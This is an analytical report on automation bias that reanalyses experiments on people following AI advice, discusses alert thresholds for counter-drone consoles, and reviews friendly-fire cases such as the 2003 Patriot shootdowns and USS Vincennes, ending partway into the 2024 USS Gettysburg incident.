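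To measure mistakes, the researchers used the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer, and only the cases with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Right advice "rejected" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

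The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds counted, including rounds in which that mistake was impossible. People could follow wrong advice only in the rounds where the advice was wrong, which were about half of the total, so the rate at which they followed wrong advice when they received it is roughly double the published figure. The last row confirms this with a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's knowledge and opinions of AI.

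The rejection figures have a more serious fault. The totals seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, although the paper describes the analysis as limited to rounds in which the advice contradicted it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, so they received AI advice in about 519 easier rounds altogether. The researchers counted 516, which is too many if only contradictory advice was included. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580 rounds, and the researchers counted 1,592.

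The researchers scored people as following advice only if they switched to it, so people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the adviser agreed counted as rejecting the advice. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down 89% of it, and the share for civilians would be 90%. Many of these people must have agreed with the adviser from the start. By this method, somebody who got every aircraft right unaided would score as averse to algorithms whenever the advice was right.

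The cadets may have been much more willing than the civilians to accept correction. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, about what guessing would give. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, right advice contradicted the cadets about 59 times and they accepted it 29 times, a RAIR of 0.49. The civilians accepted it 78 times out of about 382, a RAIR of 0.20. These estimates are rough because the paper does not report the accuracy of first answers in those rounds. If the civilians had been right 65% of the time, their RAIR would rise to 0.28. Even so, the nearly equal figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are not evidence that the two groups were equally averse to advice, and they cannot support the paper's claim that people in both groups discounted right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

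The finding about wrong advice is better supported. The same assumption about first answers gives an RSR of 0.90 for the cadets and 0.65 for the civilians, so leaving out people who already agreed with the wrong advice widens the gap. In the statistical model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times the civilians', and the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.81. It is fairly certain that the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

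### Believing that a system has been tested

The cadets also responded to the adviser's description, switching their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians switched at almost the same rate either way (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the 6.5% and 11.6% in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the error affects every rate by the same factor, the cadets still switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser.

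The researchers regard this as a sign that cadets match their confidence to a system's proven quality. The habit is sensible, and the cadets had no reason to doubt the description. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a maker who had manipulated its accuracy figures would benefit from the same habit.

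The description was the same whether the aircraft was easy or hard to identify, so the result does not show how cadets would respond to a confidence score that changed from track to track.

The researchers also did not measure omission errors. In the rounds without advice, people gave one answer and moved on, so nobody had the chance to notice something the system had missed. An operator who had learned to stop watching the raw picture could therefore score very well on this test.

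The cadets differed from the civilians in more than their military education. They were better at the task, 59% had a technical education compared with 36% of the civilians, and they took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Their training may explain why they resisted wrong advice, as the researchers suggest, but so could these other differences.

Scores on a questionnaire about general trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Raees and Papangelis likewise warn that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

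### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to trust it too much, and those who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount. They scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience, and estimated how often people with each score would switch to follow AI advice. The rate was 20% for those with the lowest scores, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. This pattern matches their prediction, although the differences are modest.

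The top end of the curve also rests on only 25 participants, those who answered both questions in the knowledge quiz correctly. A higher switching rate is not in itself automation bias, because switching from a wrong answer to right advice is an improvement. A supplementary figure shows what share of switches were corrections. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches by those who knew least about AI were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most.

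Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong switched to AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with about 18% for those with a perfect score. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, because people had seen their results. But it also measures ability, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their answers.

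The source of the advice had a small effect, which depended on how that source was described. People switched most often for a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm. A label like "AI-assisted" on a console may therefore raise or lower an operator's trust, depending on what else the operator has heard about the system.

The definition of automation bias as a cue put in place of one's own checking comes from work of the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, which Horowitz and Kahn cite. It includes a 1999 paper with Mark Burdick, *Does automation bias decision-making?*

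By that definition, the fault is failing to check, which a switching rate does not measure. A cadet might look again at a blurred tail, reasonably decide that the adviser had a point, and change to the wrong answer. That counts as a commission error, just as it would if the cadet had changed without looking. The luggage-screening experiment came closer to measuring whether people checked, because it recorded how much of each picture they uncovered before deciding. A console could similarly log whether the operator opened the camera picture before accepting a label, and how long it stayed open.

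### Whether false alarms or misses do more damage

In all of these experiments, participants received advice on almost every trial. A counter-drone console gives no alert for most tracks, so an operator also has to decide how much to rely on the absence of an alert.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones in a simulation with a collision-warning aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Earlier research had found that the two kinds of error affect people's behaviour differently, but it was unclear whether this was due to a difference in trust or to one kind being easier to notice. Jackson and colleagues therefore made the errors equally noticeable.

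Trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of unreliable aid, but behaviour differed. People acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and they were more willing to skip checking when an aid prone to false alarms gave no warning. Both responses make sense, because an aid that seldom gives false alarms deserves attention when it sounds, and one that warns too readily has probably not missed much. A trust questionnaire would not have shown this difference, so an evaluator has to measure compliance and reliance separately.

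On a real console, false alarms are usually easier to notice than missed drones. A false alarm draws the operator's attention to what turns out to be a gull, while a missed drone may cross the site without anyone learning of it. At the example site, the classifier produces 49 false "drone" labels a day and misses one drone. Its operators will have far more experience of false alarms, so their compliance is likely to suffer first, while they may go on relying on the absence of an alarm even though it sometimes means a missed drone.

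This affects where a maker should set the alert threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches 16 of 20 drones a day instead of 19, and gives 10 false alarms instead of 49. It looks worse on a test of the classifier alone. But if operators act on 90% of alerts at the strict setting and only half at the loose one, they respond to about 14 drones at the strict setting and between nine and ten at the loose one. Operators respond to more drones at the strict setting whenever the loose setting's extra false alarms would reduce their compliance by more than about a sixth.

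These compliance figures are invented, and Jackson and colleagues' abstract does not report rates that could replace them. The strict setting also leaves four drones a day without an alert, so it suits a site only if somebody has time to watch the raw picture. Before choosing, a buyer could run the same exercise at both settings and count how many drones crews respond to at each.

### Why steady accuracy can produce more errors of trust

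*What is Human in Judgment* quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. This is probably because people keep checking an aid they have recently seen fail.

The cadet study concludes that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. However, the aid that varied between high and low accuracy was both less steady and less accurate on average than the consistently accurate one. People may stop checking because of the steadiness, the high accuracy or both. The distinction makes little difference at a site where the labels have been right for months, because operators there have had both.

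More automation bias does not always mean more mistakes in total. If 20 labels in 100 are wrong and the operator follows 30% of the wrong ones, the operator makes six commission errors. If a better classifier gives only five wrong labels in 100, an operator who has almost stopped checking and follows 80% of them makes four.

That calculation assumes that the wrong labels are spread evenly over time. They may instead arrive together, when fog rolls in or an attacker brings a new kind of drone. If 50 of 100 labels are wrong and the operator still follows 80% of the wrong ones, that makes 40 errors. A classifier's long record of accuracy offers little protection then, because it is also the operator's reason not to check the labels.

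### Who took part in the experiments

None of these experiments tested serving counter-drone crews on live consoles. The participants were cadets, students, people with some experience of AI and members of the public. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without special knowledge of the task or AI. The reports of about half of the 22 acknowledged this as a limitation.

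Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. The later experiment with cadets is evidence against that. The cadets were much better at the task and about half as likely to follow wrong advice, even though they had never done it as a job.

It is hard to say whether experienced crews would do even better. They know what a gull looks like on their own radar, which should help them reject a false label. Raees and Papangelis also cite research suggesting that people rely less on bad advice when being right matters more to them. But a crew on a quiet site may have seen thousands of harmless tracks and hardly any attacks, and a ten-round test cannot reproduce that experience.

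An ordinary shift log would not be enough to calculate RAIR and RSR. It may record the label and what the operator did, but both measures also require the operator's opinion before the label appeared and the object's true identity. If a track disappears behind a hill and nobody finds out what it was, the evaluator cannot tell whether the operator was right to dismiss it.

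## How Patriot crews came to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Air-defence crews have followed wrong cues in war, and in two cases investigators later worked out what the crews had fired at. Both cases involved the US Army's Patriot missile system and happened eleven days apart during the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where the crew watches the displays. It reports to a battalion headquarters, whose control centre can direct several batteries. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are fairly short-range rockets. It had no assigned role against aircraft. The rules allowed crews to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which fly towards a radar by following its signal.

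Under these rules, the software's classification of an object as an anti-radiation missile also established that the object was hostile and that the crew was allowed to fire, because only an enemy would be attacking a Patriot radar.

### The Tornado, 22 March

Tornado ZG710 of the Royal Air Force (RAF) was the second of two aircraft returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The RAF held a Board of Inquiry, and its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The published summary gives the order of events but only one clock time:

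1. Before the engines started, ground crew tested the aircraft's IFF in Mode 4, the encrypted version, and it worked. The procedures did not require them to test the other modes.
2. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no fault. However, the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered an IFF query at any point in its flight.
3. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the crew checked that the IFF switches were in the right position, and the pilot began to descend towards the base.
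4. The descent matched the flight profile that Patriot's software associated with an anti-radiation missile. The battery's display showed the symbol for one, coming directly towards the crew.
5. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply.
6. The crew launched. At 2348 hours (0248 on 23 March, local time) the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the dead as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator. The missile killed them instantly, and neither had tried to eject.

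The Board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the Board listed eight contributory factors, and five of them concerned Patriot and its crew. One was the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

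The IFF query added little as a second check on the label, because the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria for the classification. The crew was counting the same missing reply twice. Neither an anti-radiation missile nor a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would have replied.

The crew had few other ways to check an aircraft's identity. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. Without a data link they could not see the wider airspace, and the Board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as another contributory factor, but if the transponder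 had lost all power, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The Board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it. Hawley mentions the figure in passing to illustrate how little time ballistic missiles allow, but the crew believed they were facing an anti-radiation missile. The Board's figure is probably better because the Board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

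The time available matters because the Board also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had held their fire. A crew with a minute to decide could have spent part of it waiting. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, because it would have been heading for their own radar.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

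After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired. Patriot could stay in automatic mode and follow a track, but it could not engage until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation 20 months later, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported what was in it. Taken together with Hawley's account, it gives this sequence:

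1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's control centre, which also marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too. Its crew concluded that they and the unit they were defending were the target.
3. The matching reports made the operators at both batteries and the control centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.
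4. The tactical director at the control centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
6. The engagement destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley writes that the tactical director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts may describe the same order, because "bring your launchers to ready" had the effect of an order to fire and could easily have been summarised as one. But if the centre did order a launch, the accident was a deliberate engagement of a misidentified aircraft, much like the first.

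The accounts also differ about the track. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the jet's flight path for a missile's. In 2017 Hawley said that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference with the radar had produced a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and it found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. In 2007, however, Hawley had described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version, so the cause of the track remains uncertain.

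If interference did create the track, it may also have caused the second battery's report. The operators treated that report as confirmation, as a counter-drone operator might when two sensors mistake the same gull for a drone. The control centre could not correct the error because it was working from the same reports.

The precaution taken after the first accident helped cause the second. Putting the launchers on standby stopped them from firing, but the software still decided whether to fire. A single order, which sounded like an instruction to prepare, was enough to take the launchers off standby and let the software fire them.

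### What two in eleven means

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two against friendly aircraft killed three people. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. It also recorded a third friendly-fire incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

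Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the long-run share of mistaken engagements reliably, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Mistaken shootdowns were a much smaller share of sorties. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, and estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. This created a base-rate problem, because even rare errors could make up a large share of the missile labels. If the software had wrongly labelled only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false labels alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of the missile labels would have been false.

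The pooled figure of nine correct engagements out of eleven also combines two labels with different results. Nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were correct, but the only target engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Success against ballistic missiles was no evidence that the anti-radiation label was reliable, but crews learned to trust the system as a whole.

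### Why Hawley expected accidents like these

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. He traces the accidents to decisions the Army and its contractors made years earlier.

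The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they do not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably.

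Hawley writes that Patriot's automatic mode has few "decision leverage points", places where the crew can influence what the software does next. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores its operator. Semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 5 and automatic mode is close to level 6, but switching from the first to the second changes the operator's job from giving permission to catching mistakes.

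An operator can trade control with a computer, letting it take over a job completely, or share control, with each handling different parts of the job at the same time. An operator who switches Patriot to automatic for a ballistic missile is trading control. With shared control, the software might calculate the interception while the crew decides whether the target is real.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades that began in 1988 let the system engage ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed. The Army took the war as proof that the system worked, although scientists disputed how well Patriot had performed against the Scuds. By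 2003, the culture in Patriot units emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question.

After 1991 the Army cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. An Army board later criticised training that relied on "rote drills", and considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The RAF Board found that crews had learned to recognise generic threats but had not practised identifying false alarms. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but these findings did not reach the operators.

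Up to 40 American units were on duty for 30 days and had 11 engagements among them, or roughly one per unit every 109 days. A crew might therefore spend a whole deployment watching harmless tracks and then have a minute or less to recognise the exception. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for so long when nothing unusual is happening. People who have been monitoring also need time to understand a situation before they can take control.

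Hawley had made much of this argument before the accidents, in a 1992 paper. He reports that a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. An early warning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but the paper was not published until 2005, as *The Human Side of Automation*, and Hawley is the only source for the specialist's remark. He also concedes that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur and poor at predicting how many. His account therefore makes the accidents understandable, but it cannot show how much each factor contributed.

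### Operator error

According to Hawley, an Army board recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the engagement after the launch. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, and the board judged there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley objected that this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the command may have rejected the board's recommendation.

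Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported the command's conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Operators contributed to both accidents. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, and in the second case the tactical director should have known which mode the batteries were in. But different crews made similar mistakes eleven days apart, and in the second case two batteries and a control centre accepted the same false missile track. Replacing one careless person would probably not have prevented either accident. To abort the interceptor in time, the director had to realise within seconds that a launcher had fired and that the target was not a missile, while two batteries were reporting that it was.

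### Identification and software faults

The Defense Science Board gave more weight to technical failures. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the board's members were puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The board also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the AWACS radar aircraft did not routinely share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".

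The broken IFF transponder was the clearest single cause of the Tornado's loss, because a working one would have saved the aircraft. It was not necessarily the most important thing to fix, since equipment will fail somewhere among 41,000 flights and a safe system has to cope when it does. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. An IFF failure is also a poor explanation of the F/A-18 accident if the software was following a track that did not belong to any aircraft.

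The software's part is clearer. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and it accepted a false ballistic-missile track. Better software might have prevented both accidents. But in 2006 the Army tested an upgrade meant to correct many of the faults found in Iraq, and crews still shot down friendly aircraft in the exercises. The upgrade alone was not enough, but Hawley observed those crews and thought their training inadequate, so it is unclear from the test whether the remaining problem lay in the software or the people.

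Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon develops weapons. Engineers settle the requirements early, build the system and do most of the serious testing near the end, when it is too expensive to change the design. Evaluators who noticed crews struggling tended to record it as a training problem for somebody else to solve later, and it usually went unsolved.

The Defense Science Board's report concerned equipment as much as people, but it recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new displays, software and training. The full report is classified, and only a short summary is public.

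### Organisation, and the comparison with Aegis

In his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, Scott McCarthy (2013) looked for causes further up the chain of command. He used the engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Under this method, each level of an organisation should limit what the level below can do and receive reports on whether the limits are working. McCarthy applied it to the Tornado case at seven levels, from the battery and the aircraft up to the headquarters that ran the war.

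The method reveals failures outside the control van. The battalion let the battery operate with only one working source of identification. Even without a data link, headquarters could have used the radio relay to tell the crew to narrow the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the crew could have typed in the new values. The air command set approach procedures for Ali Al Salem that did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Liaison officers at both the air and the land headquarters apparently did not make sure that each side knew what the other was doing.

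McCarthy also judged that the relay was too slow for the crew to check a single track with headquarters during the supposed attack, so the voice link was useful mainly in the hours before the engagement.

McCarthy's evidence is thinner than the seven levels suggest. He relied on the published summaries by the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board, so he mostly inferred the reasons for decisions at the higher headquarters. His method is also designed to avoid blaming individuals, which made it likely to find organisational causes. Even so, the RAF Board's findings include the missing codes, the late equipment and the approach route, and the crew could not have corrected any of them during that minute.

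In their paper on automation bias, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships. They argue that the Army leaned towards trusting the system and the Navy towards trusting the human operator. If they are right, operators with comparable technology can learn quite different habits, depending on doctrine and training as well as on the individual.

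The comparison does not show that the Navy's way is safer. An Aegis cruiser has a combat information centre, whereas Hawley describes two people conducting the engagement from a Patriot control van. The two systems also defend different things in different surroundings, and have had too few accidents to compare their rates fairly. An Aegis ship, USS Vincennes, shot down an airliner in 1988 despite human control. After 2003 the Army tried an arrangement similar to the Navy's, in which a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion would take over the decision to fire. In the 2006 test, the Army still had to establish whether this would improve decisions without making them too slow.

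An organisation can also overcorrect. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so this drawback never became visible.

### How much automation bias explains

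In a 2007 report, Hawley described automation bias as the last in the series of causes that led to the accidents. Both crews accepted a wrong label, but they differed in how much they could check it and in what the operators intended.

The table describes how some changes might have affected each accident. The finding about the Mode 4 reply comes from the RAF Board, and the other entries are judgments based on the published accounts.

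| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A Mode 4 reply from the aircraft | Would have prevented the engagement | Probably no help if the track was false |
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Would probably have prevented it | No effect, because the label was "ballistic missile" |
| A data link to the battalion | Would probably have helped | Doubtful, because the control centre shared the mistake |
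| Operator consent before every launch | No effect if the crew had already consented | Would have allowed the second look, on Hawley's account |
| A more sceptical crew | Might have waited until the software changed the label | Might have doubted the track, but could still have given the "ready" order |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error, but they had checked the IFF and had no camera or data link that would have contradicted the label. A sceptical crew might have waited, but the Army had trained this one to engage early and trust the system. When an organisation teaches people to accept a cue, they do so partly out of obedience, and correcting this means changing what they are taught.

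In the F/A-18 case, automation bias is a good explanation of why the operators accepted the false missile and became surer of it as the reports agreed. If Hawley is right about the order, automation bias does not explain the launch, because the tactical director wanted to prepare without firing and had not yet left the decision to the system. The fatal error would then have been a misunderstanding about which mode the system was in. If the control centre deliberately ordered the launch, automation bias explains much more.

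Automation bias contributed to both accidents by leading crews to accept a false label, but bias alone would not have caused either. Other faults produced the label, removed the means of checking it and, in the second accident, turned a preparatory order into a launch.

### What carries over to counter-drone consoles

The 4,000-to-1 ratio has a close parallel at any site where hostile drones are rare, and so does the missing IFF reply. A counter-drone rule may label a drone hostile because it sends no identity signal. The operator may then look for a signal, find none and become more confident in the label. For small drones, a missing signal is even weaker evidence than it was for the Tornado. The console should show which evidence the label already uses so that the operator doesn't count it twice.

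Broad criteria are also a risk. A maker who sells one console worldwide has a reason to write rules that cover every threat, as Patriot's designers did. Whoever sets up the console at an airport or base should narrow those rules to the threats expected there and review them when the threats change. A portable unit that arrives before its network connection may also lack flight plans and the positions of friendly drones. Its operators need a stricter rule for engaging until the connection works, or they will be in the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

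The order to bring launchers to ready shows a risk of consoles that save time by aiming the weapon during the camera check. If the system is in automatic mode and is waiting only for the weapon to be ready, aiming the weapon will cause it to fire. Preparing to fire and permitting fire should be separate controls, and the screen should always show what will happen if the operator does nothing. An interceptor that searches for its own target may also hit something other than the track the operator approved, so a "friendly aircraft nearby" warning has to cover the space around the track.

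Some of these lessons do not transfer directly to counter-drone consoles that use neural networks. Patriot matched tracks against criteria that people had programmed, and its crews saw a symbol without a learned confidence score. The inquiry could identify those criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network may have no such rules to read, so investigators would have to test it on many similar tracks to find out why it failed. A confidence score might not have helped the Tornado crew, because their track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile and a score based on the same evidence would probably have been high.

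Patriot's usual targets were also much faster than small drones. A ballistic missile can leave a crew only seconds, while the 20 m/s drone in the earlier time budget took 75 seconds to arrive. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which is not much less, but they had no way to use that time to check what the track was. A counter-drone operator can often point a camera at the track and, unless the drone is attacking the console itself, does not have to decide while believing that everyone in the van may die within seconds.

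## Cases in which crews misjudged a track in other ways

Both Patriot crews in 2003 accepted an incorrect label. Other crews have misjudged tracks when the data on their screens was correct, when an alert carried no label, or when their IFF system had failed without their knowing. Military investigators examined three of the cases below in detail. The other three involve friendly drones and are less certain because the accounts come from news reports.

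### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iran's air force used the same airport. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the ship destroyed the airliner and killed all of the roughly 290 people on board.

The Aegis system on the Vincennes recorded second by second what the ship's radar and IFF equipment picked up, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's reports with the tapes. His findings are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

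| | What the crew told the captain | What the ship's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Type | An Iranian F-14 fighter, judging by a military IFF code | Only a Mode 3 code, which civil and military aircraft both use |
| Altitude | Descending rapidly towards the ship | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Speed | Increasing | Increasing, to about 380 knots, in a normal climb |
| Course | Off its route and moving into an attack position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line |
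| Radio | No answer to repeated warnings | No answer |

The crew had marked the track "unknown – assumed enemy" as soon as it left the coast, because standing orders gave that label to every track from Iran. An operator checked the timetable of commercial flights, but the airliner was 27 minutes late. The operator's IFF display then briefly showed a Mode 2 code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had set the equipment to query the area around the airport and had to adjust it by hand to follow a track. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else objected.

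The altitude reports are harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening misreads information that does not fit. Three other people in the room also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently.

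The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at his own readout. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to the data. The captain was watching the gunboats on the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and the final decision took less than a minute. He had planned to engage at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about half as far away. Two senior commanders who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not decide the outcome, since the aircraft was still approaching and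 had not answered. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably given what he had been told.

Crowe also wrote that without the F-14 report the crew would probably have done the same, because the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" until someone proved otherwise. If he was right, the standing order did more harm than the stray IFF code. It required the crew to label the aircraft on a guess based on where it took off, and left them a few minutes to disprove it. Crist said he would have the order corrected.

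### Whether Aegis had identified an airliner

Kahn and colleagues present the case as one of bias against automation. They write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off, and that the crew failed to recognise this. The radar and IFF data were accurate, but the investigation does not support the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. According to Crowe, Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify the type of an aircraft, and people had to make that judgment. The radar operators could not even tell how large the object was, and the only labels on the track were the ones the crew entered.

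The console therefore held evidence consistent with an airliner, but it gave no automated classification for the crew to overrule. Even correct evidence did not prove that the track was an airliner, because military aircraft can also use Mode 3 and climb.

The case fits the four outcomes only in part. Accepting the stray Mode 2 code was a commission error, since the display attached a signal to a track it probably did not come from. Nobody seems to have read the correct altitude and disbelieved it, so the altitude mistake was probably not algorithm aversion, although it resembles it. The officers relied on what a colleague said instead of checking for themselves, which resembles automation bias except that the false cue came from a person. A better classifier would not have fixed that. Crowe proposed a simpler change, which was to show on the main screen whether an aircraft is climbing or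 descending.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Thirty-six years later, in the early hours of 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The carrier's strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Gettysburg then mistook an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier for another cruise missile and shot it down. The two crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

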